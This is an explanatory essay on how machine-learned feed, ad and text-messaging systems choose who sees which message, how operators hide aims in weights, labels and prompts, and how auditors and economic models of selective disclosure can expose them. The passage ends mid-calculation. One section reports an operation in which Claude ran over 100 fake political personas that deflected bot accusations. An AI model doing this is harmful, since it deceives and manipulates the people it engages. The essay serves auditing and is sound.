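# Hidden operator objectives in machine-learned targeting and message selection, and how to audit them

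## How machine-learned systems choose who sees which message

Online services hold far more messages than any one person could read, so they use software to choose who sees which. An advertising platform chooses among millions of ads for one free slot, a social media app chooses which new posts to show each user, and a political campaign chooses which of several texts to send to each phone number on its list. The choice usually rests on a machine-learned model, a program whose numerical rules are fitted to records of past behaviour rather than written by a programmer. The model estimates how a given person will react to a given message, and the service uses that estimate to choose what to show or send. The operator is the party that deploys such a system and sets what it optimises, either for itself or for a paying client.

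Some chatbots now also choose which ads their users see. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT, which over 1.2 billion people use each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

An operator can pursue a hidden aim through the choice of who sees which message. Every ad or post may be accurate and unobjectionable, with the aim visible only in the pattern of who received what, or in the settings that produced that pattern. To uncover the aim, auditors need to know how a message gets from a database to a screen.

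### One post's route to the screen

Suppose Dana follows a local bakery on Instagram, and the bakery posts a photo of a new rye loaf. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a public description the company updated in June 2026, describes what happens when Dana opens the app. The system first gathers all the posts it could show from accounts she follows. This is the candidate pool, which Meta's *Ranking and content* calls "inventory" on Facebook. The system removes posts that break the platform's rules, and a lightweight model cuts the rest to about 700. Other models then predict Dana's reactions, and the system scores about 500 posts for relevance and sorts them by score.

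Meta's list of predictions includes the chance that a person will skip the post, how long they will spend on it, and the chance that they will send it to someone in a direct message or turn on a video's sound. Another prediction, made only for the post at the top, is how likely that post is to keep the person in the feed for the rest of the session, which has little to do with whether they like what the post is about.

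Choosing from a larger pool takes more stages. Instagram's Explore page draws on billions of posts, many of them from accounts the user has never followed. Meta (2023) explains that one neural network turns each user into a list of numbers and a second does the same for each post, so that a user's numbers lie close to those of posts the user would probably engage with. The system can then find candidates quickly by searching for the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. A light ranking model sorts the thousands of posts that this search returns, and a heavier model ranks the top 100 again. Meta trains the light model to predict which posts the heavy model would put at the top, so the kinds of posts that the heavy model ranks highly are also more likely to get through the earlier stage.

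Ads go through a similar funnel at higher speed. Meta's ad retrieval system, Andromeda, narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand before the main ranking begins. Meta (2026) describes a ranking model with on the order of a trillion parameters (the numbers fitted during training) that returns a result in roughly a tenth of a second, so no person reviews the individual choices.

After Explore sorts posts by score, Meta applies further rules that affect what Dana sees, for instance to push down potentially harmful posts or to keep one author from appearing twice in a row. If the bakery's photo appears, Dana taps it, likes it or scrolls past, and the app records the reaction as a training example for the next version of the model. Explore's models can retrain every hour, and Meta says it plans near-instant updates for its ad models. An auditor who examines such a system over two weeks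 is therefore examining many slightly different versions of it.

### The scoring rule

At the centre of the pipeline is a short formula:

score = Σₖ wₖ × pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted chance that the person will have reaction k, and wₖ is the weight the operator gives to that reaction. The system multiplies each chance by its weight and adds up the results. Meta's published version for Explore adds the weighted chances of a click and a like and subtracts the weighted chance that the user will ask to see less of such content, so that last reaction in effect has a negative weight. X's feed code follows the same pattern with 15 predicted reactions, as PPC Land (2026) reported.

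The estimated chances can be checked against data, while the weights reflect what the operator wants more of. Engineers may set the weights by hand or let an automated search find the values that raise a business metric, but someone still has to choose that metric.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the weights can affect the choice between the bakery's photo and a celebrity clip. Suppose a click has weight 1 and a request to see less has weight −10.

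| Post | Chance of click | Chance of like | Chance of "see less" | Score if a like weighs 2 | Score if a like weighs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery photo | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Celebrity clip | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

When the operator lowers the weight of a like from 2 to 0.5, the clip replaces the bakery post in first place, even though Dana, the posts and the predictions about them have not changed.

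For ads, the score also depends on the advertiser's bid. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, quote Facebook's explanation that the ad with the highest "total value" wins its auction. Total value combines the bid, the estimated rate at which people act on the ad, and the ad's quality and relevance, so a lower bid can beat a higher one if the platform predicts a better response. The advertiser also chooses which event to pursue, such as views, clicks or sales, and the platform looks for people likely to produce it.

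### Learning by trial

A system of this kind records how Dana reacted to the message it showed, but it gets no data on how Dana would have reacted to the others. If a few unlucky early results make its estimate for the bakery's photo too low, the system stops showing the photo and collects no new data to correct the mistake.

In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) treated the choice of stories for Yahoo's front page as a contextual bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing a row of them can find the best one only by spending money on the others. In a contextual bandit, each round begins with a description of the current user and the available articles. The algorithm picks one article, receives a payoff of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and updates its estimates.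 It aims to minimize regret, which is the expected payoff of always picking the best article minus the expected payoff of the algorithm's own picks. To do so, it must mostly exploit, by showing the article that looks best, and sometimes explore, by showing one whose payoff is uncertain to improve its estimates.

The simplest method is epsilon-greedy. With a small probability ε, the system picks a message at random, and otherwise it picks the message it currently ranks highest. With five messages and ε at 10%, the top-ranked message goes out with probability 0.92 (90% plus a one-fifth share of the random picks) and each of the others with probability 0.02. These probabilities are called propensities. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (2025), which models a platform that updates once per batch of users, describes this kind of random exploration as widespread in production recommender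 systems, because it is easy to build and can handle feedback that arrives in batches.

Li and colleagues proposed a more selective method, LinUCB. It adds to each article's estimated click rate a bonus that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate, then shows the article with the highest total. On a Yahoo dataset of more than 33 million events, their approach got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored differences between users. Under either method, a person sometimes gets a message because the system has little data about that message, so one odd message is weak evidence of the operator's goals.

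Exploration does not help if the system learns from the wrong signal. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a large consumer marketplace that chooses among five push notifications for each user. The business wanted conversions, such as purchases or bookings, but those take weeks to show up, so the system trained on a proxy, a same-day signal used in their place. Users who gave the signal were more likely to convert, which made the proxy look sound, but the messages that scored higher on it tended to convert worse (a rank correlation of about −0.8). Because there were only five messages to compare, Lee and colleagues treat this as a warning sign rather than a firm result. In a later test, they replaced the proxy and gave a random message to 10% of users so that the system would keep collecting data on all five.

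### Targeting, message selection and delivery

People often use "targeting" for everything described so far. It helps to separate three choices.

Targeting means choosing who receives a given message. For example, a dental practice might send the same check-up reminder to every patient it has not seen for a year.

Message selection starts with a given person and chooses one of several messages to send them. Once a food-delivery app has decided to notify Dana at noon, it still has to choose what the notification will say. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) gives the example of a lunch offer on a rainy day, where an appeal to convenience may work better than a generic discount for the same recommended restaurant. When a language model writes the text on the spot, no one can list the possible messages in advance, and Dana may be the only person who ever receives that wording.

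Delivery is the platform's choice of who sees an ad within the audience the advertiser asked for. If a supermarket advertises a cashier's job to every adult in a city, but its budget covers only some of them, the platform decides which ones see the ad. Delivery skew is any difference in makeup between the people who saw the ad and the people eligible to see it.

On the largest platforms, one company increasingly controls targeting, delivery and wording. Meta's Advantage+ tools build audiences, divide budgets and adjust bids automatically, and Meta says that more than a million advertisers used its generative tools to make over 15 million ads in one month. An advertiser who accepts every default gives Meta control of targeting and delivery, and perhaps much of the wording.

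### Who the operator is

For an advertising platform, the operator is the company that runs the auction and makes the predictions, such as Meta or Google. For a social media feed, the operator is the company that owns the app and sets the weights, and it can have its own aim without a paying client.

According to a Republican strategist interviewed in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), a person writes and sends the first campaign text in almost all cases, and a bot takes over when the voter replies. The replies then inform later messaging. CMOtech US reports that one such tool adds every exchange to an individual voter file, which campaigns can use to build new audience segments. A voter who asks about property tax today may be added to a property-tax segment next week.

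A bot's operator is whoever sets its goals. A campaign that configures the software itself is the operator. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes a 2026 race for Wisconsin's Supreme Court in which a political action committee, Defend Our Courts, hired a vendor, Convos, to text more than a million voters. Convos trained its bot on the record and positions of the candidate, Chris Taylor, and the bot held more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. Convos was the operator, and the committee was the sponsor, meaning a client whose interests the operator has agreed to advance. If the committee also set the bot's goals, it was a second operator.

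A chatbot can also have sponsors. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots sponsored by businesses that people can talk to after clicking an ad in ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). OpenAI is the operator and the business is the sponsor. Ordinary ChatGPT ads appear below the answer. A language model interprets the conversation and runs the auction for the ad slot, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). The selection also draws on the ad's text and hints from the advertiser (OpenAI, *Ads in ChatGPT*). OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that answers stay independent of the ads. It also says the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*.

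Two operators with different aims can also influence who sees the same message. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes work with a US state agency that used Google Search ads to promote a website for small business owners. The agency wanted its audience to match the state's population, half men and half women. It set the campaign's goal and budget, while Google ran the predictions and the auction. Google's system consistently showed the ads more often to users whom Google had labelled male. An observer who concluded from this lopsided audience that the agency preferred men would have been wrong.

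To avoid that sort of error, an observer needs an audit, a systematic examination of what a system does or what its operator has set it to do. In a black-box audit, the auditor can observe only the system's inputs and outputs, while in a white-box audit the auditor can also examine the model's internal workings. Ali and colleagues note that most outside researchers have had to work with black boxes, changing the inputs and watching how the outputs respond. In the bakery example, a black-box auditor could see that the photo and the clip had traded places, but not why. Examining the model that predicts clicks and likes would not explain the change either, because the weight that changed is in the separate formula that combines the model's predictions.

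## What an operator's objective is and where it enters the system

The celebrity clip overtook the bakery's photo in Dana's feed because the operator lowered one weight. If asked what the objective behind that change was, an engineer might say that likes should count for less, a manager that people should stay in the app longer, and a critic that the company wants to fill the feed with celebrities. Each means something different by "objective", and evidence for one answer may not support the others.

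### Purpose, configured objective, proxy and effect

A city health department, for example, might text residents about flu vaccines. Its purpose, meaning what it hopes to achieve by running the system, is to get more people vaccinated. Vaccination records take weeks to arrive, so the department trains its model to predict a proxy, which is whether someone will tap the booking link. The configured objective is the full quantity the department tells the system to maximise. Here it might be expected taps minus a penalty for each expected unsubscription, with a limit of two texts per person a month. The effect is whatever then happens in the city, whether or not the department wanted it.

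Taps are a poor proxy for the department's purpose if most of the people who tap had planned to get the vaccine anyway. The configured objective conflicts with that purpose if the penalty for unsubscribing is so heavy that the system avoids hesitant residents, whom the department most hopes to persuade. The configured objective can also change while the proxy stays the same. A neighbouring city could use the identical model of taps without any penalty, and its system would text different people.

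The effect can differ from each of the other three. A teasing headline may raise taps, the proxy, without raising vaccinations. The system may follow its settings exactly and send most of its texts to young people because they tap more, even though nobody entered anything about age. And if news of an outbreak sends people to the clinics, the department gets what it wanted, but not because of its texts.

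Operators accept a gap between their goal and the proxy they optimize because they have little choice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that a platform has no good way to connect a decision about a single post to a distant goal such as revenue, whereas clicks and likes give it feedback on every post. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the predicted chance of a click, which led clickbait thumbnails to spread across the site. Because it did not want this effect, YouTube switched to expected watch time, under which a video that the viewer abandons after a minute counts for one minute.

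### What a change of weights can do

An operator can also change the result without changing any of the proxies. Suppose a feed has one free slot and two messages, and scores each message by how likely it is to be clicked and how likely it is to be shared.

| | Chance of click | Chance of share | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
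| Message 2 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

With equal weights, the system selects message 1. When a share counts four times as much as a click, it selects message 2, although neither the messages nor the predictions have changed. The two messages tie at 0.12 when a share counts twice as much as a click. In this example, an operator could therefore raise the weight of a share from 1 to 1.9 without changing the selection, then switch it to message 2 by raising the weight slightly further, to 2.1.

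Facebook made a much larger change in 2017, when its ranking algorithm began treating emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry" as five times more valuable than a like, according to internal documents described in The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Reactions Now More Important Than Likes* quoted the company at the time as saying that it would weigh reactions "a little more than Likes", so readers of the announcement could tell the direction of the change but not its size.

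In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced an overhaul to promote "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported the internal point system from company documents. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. A post with four significant comments therefore earned 120 points, more than a post with 100 likes, before Facebook applied further multipliers for how closely people were connected.

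Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The documents show another, less publicised motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared people would eventually leave. The public account was incomplete but not plainly false. Time on the platform fell after the change, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and the decline in comments slowed.

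The points also rewarded arguments, since people write a lot of comments when they argue. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts toward outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80% negative. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. But several kinds of internal evidence indicated a change in the same direction, including surveys in which many users said their feeds had got worse. By September 2020 a reaction was worth between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

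Weights also matter in online shopping. Zhang (2026), in *The Limits of Recommender Systems*, notes that during a 2024 sale the Chinese shopping platform Pinduoduo reportedly gave extra weight in search and recommendations to products whose sellers cut their prices. Chinese guidance issued in 2025 and 2026 urged platforms to give more weight to product quality and sellers' service records.

### Other places to set the objective

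An operator who wants message 2 to win can leave the weights alone and work elsewhere in the system.

The training label is the outcome that the model learns to predict. LinkedIn's InstaJob algorithm decides which members to notify about a new job, and Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, printed the formula for its label:

Y = α × (applied, no recruiter attention) + 1 × (applied, recruiter attention)

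Each bracket equals 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. A member who never applies therefore scores 0, one who applies but whom recruiters ignore scores α, and one who applies and gets their attention scores 1. LinkedIn notifies every member whose predicted score is above a shared threshold. The paper describes α only as a proprietary number between 0 and 1.

The value of α can change who gets a notification. Suppose, using invented figures, that Ana has a 40% chance of applying and being ignored and a 5% chance of applying and getting attention, while for Ben the chances are 5% and 20%. If α is 0.1, Ana scores 0.09 and Ben about 0.21. If α is 0.9, Ana scores 0.41 and Ben about 0.25. With a threshold of 0.3, Ana gets a notification when α is 0.9, but neither of them gets one when α is 0.1.

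Yu and Saint-Jacques were LinkedIn employees testing the company's algorithms for gender bias. They wrote that the exact form of the objective for a second algorithm, "People You May Know", "is redacted". They tested whether equally qualified candidates get equal scores, and they defined "qualified" by the algorithm's own objective. This separates the algorithm's errors from its users' prejudices, as they intended, but it also means that a system can pass the test while optimizing for an objective its users would reject. For example, if recruiters tend to ignore older applicants, older applicants count as less qualified by definition.

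In advertising, the optimisation event, which is the event the client chooses to pursue, has the same role. If a shoe shop asks for video views instead of purchases, its ad will go to people who watch a lot of videos rather than people who resemble past buyers.

The candidate pool limits every later step. If message 1 never enters the pool, message 2 wins under any weights. Zhu (2026), in *Position*, argues that people who think of recommenders as ranking systems overlook the platform's control over which candidates are available.

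Filters then remove or demote some of the messages that got in. The Knight First Amendment Institute simulated a post that spreads as users reshare it. Cutting each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% barely affected its reach, but a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. The exact figures depend on the simulated network, but they show how a modest cut in visibility can have a drastic effect. Someone whose post is demoted may not notice, since reach varies widely anyway.

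Budgets can outweigh the model's predictions. A campaign that spends 90% of its budget on an ad about crime and 10% on one about schools has largely decided what voters will see before any model makes a prediction.

If a language model writes the messages, the operator can put the objective into its instructions. In an experiment in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026), a model wrote short product recommendations from the customer's needs and the evidence about an item. The researchers changed only a block of policy text, which called for strict transparency, balanced advice or exaggeration. A customer who reads the recommendation does not see that text. The operator can also fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples. If those examples keep favouring one brand of running shoe, the model may come to recommend that brand more often without any written instruction.

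### Sixteen things a recommender can be for

An operator can use the same settings to pursue many objectives. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) list the objectives that typically guide a platform's recommendations. They use independent advice as a benchmark and compare fifteen other objectives with it. The table follows their categories, with invented examples of what an online shop might do when Dana searches for a kettle.

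| Group | Objective | What the shop might do |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Independent advice | Recommend the kettle that suits Dana best |
| Immediate value | Third-party transaction monetization | Favour the outside seller that pays the highest commission |
| | Own-offer monetization | Favour the shop's own brand |
| | End-user surplus extraction | Show a dearer kettle because Dana seems willing to pay more |
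| | Sponsored recommendation | Favour a maker that paid for the top position |
| | Advertising inventory generation | Arrange the results so that Dana passes more ad slots |
| | Preference learning | Show a glass kettle to find out whether Dana likes glass |
| Future value | Engagement and retention | Show designs that will bring Dana back to browse |
| | Perception shaping | Put a very cheap kettle first so that the shop looks cheap |
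| | Operational demand steering | Favour a kettle that is filling up a nearby warehouse |
| | Ecosystem dependence | Favour a kettle that works only with the shop's own app |
| | Preserving the gateway | Demote a maker that charges less on its own website |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Third-party persuasion | Promote a gas company's article against electric kettles |
| | Ideological and social influence | Favour domestic makers because the owner is a nationalist |
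| | Welfare and public interest | Favour the kettle that wastes the least energy |
| | Platform integrity and safety | Hide a kettle with fake reviews |

Departing from independent advice is not always bad for Dana, who presumably does not want a kettle with fake reviews. It is also not possible to tell from a practice alone which objective it serves. Pinduoduo's extra weight for sellers who cut prices could save shoppers money, make the site look cheap, bring people back more often, or do all three.

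Franck and Peitz discuss this problem in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (2026), where they also show how one coefficient can decide whose interest a ranking serves. In their example, a platform scores each offer as

s = v − αp

where v is the platform's estimate of what the product is worth to the user, p is its price, and α (unrelated to LinkedIn's α) sets how much the price counts. Suppose one kettle is worth $50 to Dana and costs $40, while another is worth $45 and costs $25. If α is 0, the price does not count and the first kettle wins by 50 to 45. If α is 1, the score is what Dana gains from the purchase, and the second kettle wins by 20 to 10. When the products cost the same to supply, setting α to 1 amounts to caring only about buyers, and setting it to 0 amounts to caring equally about buyers and sellers. Both rankings could carry the heading "Recommended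 for you".

Some objectives benefit the operator only much later. *Dynamic Recommendation Bias* (Drugov and Jeon, 2026) models a streaming service that, like Netflix, charges a subscription and pays outside studios a fixed fee. Once it has paid the fee, the service gains nothing immediately by steering viewers toward its own shows, but it may still do so to strengthen its position when it next bargains with the studios. An auditor who looked only at the revenue from each viewing would find no motive for the steering.

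### Hidden operator, hidden aim, hidden selection

People may call a message covert because its recipient does not know who is behind it (a hidden operator), what that party hopes to achieve (a hidden aim), or how the recipient was chosen (hidden selection). Each can occur without the others.

A labelled ad usually involves only hidden selection. If Dana sees a supermarket's ad for a cashier's job, marked "Sponsored", she knows who paid for it and what the supermarket wants. She does not know whether the platform showed the ad mostly to women, or whether the supermarket is also advertising a manager's job that she will never see. A platform can fully comply with a labelling rule without disclosing either fact.

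Facebook disclosed only part of its aim in the 2018 feed overhaul. Users knew which company ran the feed, and Zuckerberg had told them that it would favour posts from friends and family. But the company said much less about its worry over falling engagement, and it kept the point values hidden.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) exposed an influence-for-hire service in which all three were hidden. The unknown operator used Anthropic's model Claude to manage more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with an invented persona. Claude wrote replies in the persona's language. It also decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post, based on the political aims of the operator's clients. These clients were the sponsors. Anthropic built the model but was not the operator, because it did not set those aims.

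The Hacker News (2025) reported that the service ran at least four campaigns. One promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation, and others supported political figures in Kenya and Albania. The accounts mostly expressed moderate views, and the operator had instructed them to answer accusations of being bots with humour and sarcasm. No post went viral, but the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. Someone who received a friendly comment about energy prices would have had little reason to suspect that a client was behind it, and could not have seen which posts the account ignored.

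Anthropic could find the operation because the operator's requests passed through its systems, where it uses automated tools to summarise conversations and flag harmful requests. It saw the instructions given to the model as well as the output. The campaigns looked like the work of states, but Anthropic could not confirm who the clients were.

### An aim that nobody wrote down

The influence service's clients had aims and its model had instructions, but in other cases the apparent aim may not be written down anywhere. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, made this argument about X in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (Leibniz-HBI, January 2026). He says that earlier versions of X's code openly contained a preference for posts by its owner, Elon Musk, and measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. The newer code leaves the ranking to a trained model, which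 has learned to favour posts with many likes, replies and reposts. According to Wiedemann, populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of these reactions by posting insults, emotional content and disinformation. He concludes that the model will favour those accounts, so Musk no longer needs to tell a programmer to build in a political slant.

There is good evidence for part of this. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed in reverse chronological order. The ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse. Users also did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose for them, so engagement was a poor proxy for what they said they wanted. But amplifying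 hostility does not by itself produce a right-wing slant. Wiedemann's argument also depends on one side being consistently better at provoking reactions, and X has not published the weights or training data that would help outsiders check this in the current model.

Suppose he is right about the slant. As long as nobody at X knows about it, it is an effect of the system and not anyone's aim. Once the managers know and keep the model as it is, they have chosen to allow the slant, but it still need not be their purpose. A baker may know that his ovens wake the neighbours at four in the morning and keep baking, but he would gladly switch to silent ovens if they cost the same.

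One test is to offer the operator a change that would remove the slant without reducing engagement or costing money. If the operator accepts, it was only tolerating the slant, but if it refuses, it probably wants the slant or something that comes with it. Real changes usually reduce engagement or cost money, so in practice the test is how much of either the operator would give up to remove the slant.

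Facebook faced a version of this choice. In spring 2020 it reduced the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health information and in a few countries. Hagey and Horwitz reported that when staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea. But according to an internal memo, he said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This suggests that Facebook's purpose was engagement rather than anger, but that it decided to keep the objective it had configured even though it knew anger was a result.

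The evidence in Facebook's case came from memos that recorded what managers knew and which changes they rejected. Wiedemann makes a stronger claim about X, attributing the slant to what Musk wants. Examining the ranking model cannot confirm or refute that claim, because training on the same reactions would produce the same slant whether Musk wanted it or not.

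## Why harmless messages can serve an undisclosed end

Outsiders rarely see internal memos like Facebook's. A recipient usually has only the message, and a reviewer may have thousands of messages but no record of who received each one.

### Two operators with the same archive

Suppose a town has 500 Blue voters and 500 Red voters, and an operator has two texts to send. One reminds people that the election is on Tuesday, and the other announces the public library's new opening hours. The operator sends 500 copies of each, so every voter gets one message.

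One operator splits each text evenly between the parties. Another sends every reminder to Blue voters and every library notice to Red voters. Assume that a reminder raises a person's chance of voting by 2 percentage points, a library notice doesn't affect turnout, and people vote for their own party.

| | Reminders to Blue | Reminders to Red | Expected extra Blue votes | Expected extra Red votes | Archive |
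|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 250 | 250 | 5 | 5 | 500 reminders, 500 notices |
| Blue only | 500 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 500 reminders, 500 notices |

If Red was going to win by five votes, the operator who favours Blue can expect to change the result. Total turnout rises by ten votes either way, so nobody could detect the difference from the town's turnout figures.

The two operators' archives of texts and totals are identical, so a reviewer who uses only the archives must reach the same verdict on both operators, whether by reading all 1,000 messages or by running a classifier over them.

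The general argument runs as follows:

1. Each message can be true and ordinary.
2. The aim lies in who gets which message and in what the operator withholds.
3. A recipient sees neither of these.
4. So reading the messages cannot settle what the operator was aiming at.

An operator can keep each message true and ordinary only if such messages can advance the operator's aim. Election offices routinely send reminders like this one, but an operator who wanted Red voters to turn up on Wednesday, a day late, would have to lie to them.

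Who receives which message does not, by itself, establish the operator's aim. Suppose an operator with no interest in either party tells its system to maximise total turnout with 500 reminders, and a reminder raises turnout by 2 points among Blue voters but only 1 point among Red voters. Splitting the reminders evenly would add 7.5 votes, while sending them all to Blue voters would add 10, so the system sends them all to Blue voters. A full list of recipients would reveal the skew, but it would not show whether the operator wanted Blue to win. The texts contain even less information than the list, which strengthens the conclusion that harmless messages can serve an undisclosed end.

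A single recipient sees neither the allocation nor the withheld messages, but recipients can compare what they were sent. Suppose five Blue and five Red neighbours do this and find that all the Blue ones got voting reminders and all the Red ones got library notices. If the operator had split the texts evenly and at random within each party, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,000. Ten people could therefore uncover the pattern if they knew one another's party and thought to compare a voting reminder with a library notice. They would find it harder if a language model had worded every message differently.

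### How sceptical buyers can force disclosure

Economists have long studied how far someone can mislead others by choosing which truths to tell. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a classic and reassuring result for a model in which a salesman can conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them, and a buyer decides how much to buy. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer.

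The reasoning is known as unravelling. Suppose kettles have ratings from one to five stars, all equally common, and each seller can show the rating or stay silent. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect three stars, the average. Sellers of four- and five-star kettles would then do better to show their ratings. Once they do, buyers expect an average of two stars from the silent sellers, so the three-star sellers show their ratings as well. The average among the silent sellers falls to one and a half, the two-star sellers show their ratings too, and buyers can conclude that any seller who is still silent has a one-star kettle.

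Milgrom stated explicitly that the result assumes the buyer can detect when the seller is concealing something. In the example, buyers know that every kettle has a rating. If many kettles were unrated, the seller of a one-star kettle could stay silent and pass it off as unrated.

Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that unravelling may also fail when the buyer has few options. Suppose Dana will buy one kettle if she expects it to have at least three stars, and otherwise none. If all the sellers stay silent, she expects three stars and buys. A five-star seller has nothing to gain from showing the rating, because Dana will not buy two. Many decisions that operators try to influence, such as whether to click or whether to vote, also have only two options.

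Limited attention is a further obstacle. Milgrom showed that if the buyer can take in only so many facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sceptical buyer then assumes the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported.

Personal data lets the seller choose the most favourable fact for each person. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) gives the example of ski resorts that advertise family activities to married Facebook users with children, and snowboarding and parties to younger users. In the paper's model, an offer has two features and the seller can show only one.

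Suppose a ski trip has two features, each equally likely to be worth $0 or $10 to Dana. A seller who knows nothing about her shows her one at random. If it is worth $10 to her, she should expect the other to be worth $5, for a total of $15. A seller with her data shows whichever feature she values more. That feature is worth $10 in three cases out of four, but the hidden one is also worth $10 in only one of those three, so when she sees a $10 feature, the trip is worth about $13.33 on average. Dana can work this out if she knows that the seller chose the feature for her, but otherwise she will still value the trip at $15.

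Selection of this kind can benefit the buyer. Hoffmann and colleagues found that when prices are fixed and consumers know what sellers are doing, consumers typically gain because they can learn from which feature the seller chooses to show. If Dana sees a worthless feature, she can infer that the other is worthless too. Consumers also gain whenever competition among sellers is strong enough. They are most at risk when a monopolist can set personal prices for people who are unaware of the selection. Sellers are also always tempted to collect the data secretly, since a buyer who does not expect selection will overvalue the offer.

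### Choosing the test instead of the facts

A sender can also benefit by deciding what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no evidence, the judge would acquit everyone, because each defendant is more likely innocent than guilty. If an investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants.

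The prosecutor can do better by designing a less accurate investigation. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the investigation returns "guilty" for all of them and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A defendant with a "guilty" result therefore has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

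The prosecutor in this model must report every result. In practice, senders may run further tests in private and publish only the favourable results. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) mention that Merck delayed releasing trial data linking its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. They also cite a count of 4,209 trials in which sponsors met the US regulator's one-year deadline for submitting results only about 41% of the time.

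In one model, a sender can run one public test and then a number of private ones. If the receiver knows how many private tests the sender can run, the sender can prove it is hiding nothing by running that many uninformative tests and showing all the results. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure of the number, the receiver's suspicion can hurt the sender.

Suppose a doctor prescribes no doses of a drug if she thinks it has less than a one-third chance of working, two doses if she thinks the chance is between one-third and two-thirds, and three if she thinks it is higher. After a public trial, she puts the chance at one-half. The company could now run a conclusive private trial and publish it only if the drug works. It would then sell three doses instead of two if the drug works, and still sell two if it doesn't, as long as the doctor infers nothing from its silence. But a doctor who knows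 the company could do this will infer something from its silence, so the company may do worse than if it could promise not to run private trials.

The prosecutor can still get his 60% conviction rate. The judge already convicts after a "guilty" result, which is all he wants, and after an "innocent" result she is certain the defendant is innocent, so a private test would gain him nothing. Suspicion limits selective disclosure only where the sender could have gained from hiding something.

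### What the receiver has to know

These results suggest an objection to the argument from selection, which is that sceptical people can see through selective messages if they know what the other side wants. Knowing this lets Milgrom's buyer assume the worst about whatever the salesman leaves out, and lets the doctor in the drug example discount silence. Kamenica's (2019) review of this research is explicitly about decision-makers who understand how the information they receive came about.

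The town's voters do not know this. A Blue voter who reads that the election is on Tuesday has no reason to suspect a partisan sender, and the statement is true even if he does. A Red voter who gets a library notice cannot infer anything from not getting a reminder, because she does not know that the operator had reminders to send. Even if the Blue voter learned of the plan, he might be delighted and vote anyway, since the reminder works by prompting him, not by changing his mind.

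An operator can also learn how sceptical each person is. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* by Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), a sender deals repeatedly with someone who gives evidence less weight than it deserves. The sender sees only what that person does after each message, but this is enough to estimate the weight and adjust the messages. One of their examples is a marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud. Suppose a merchant thinks that 25% of orders are fraudulent and checks an order once she believes the chance is at least 60%. If she gives evidence only 70% of its proper weight, a warning has to justify a belief of 75% before she will act:

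0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.60

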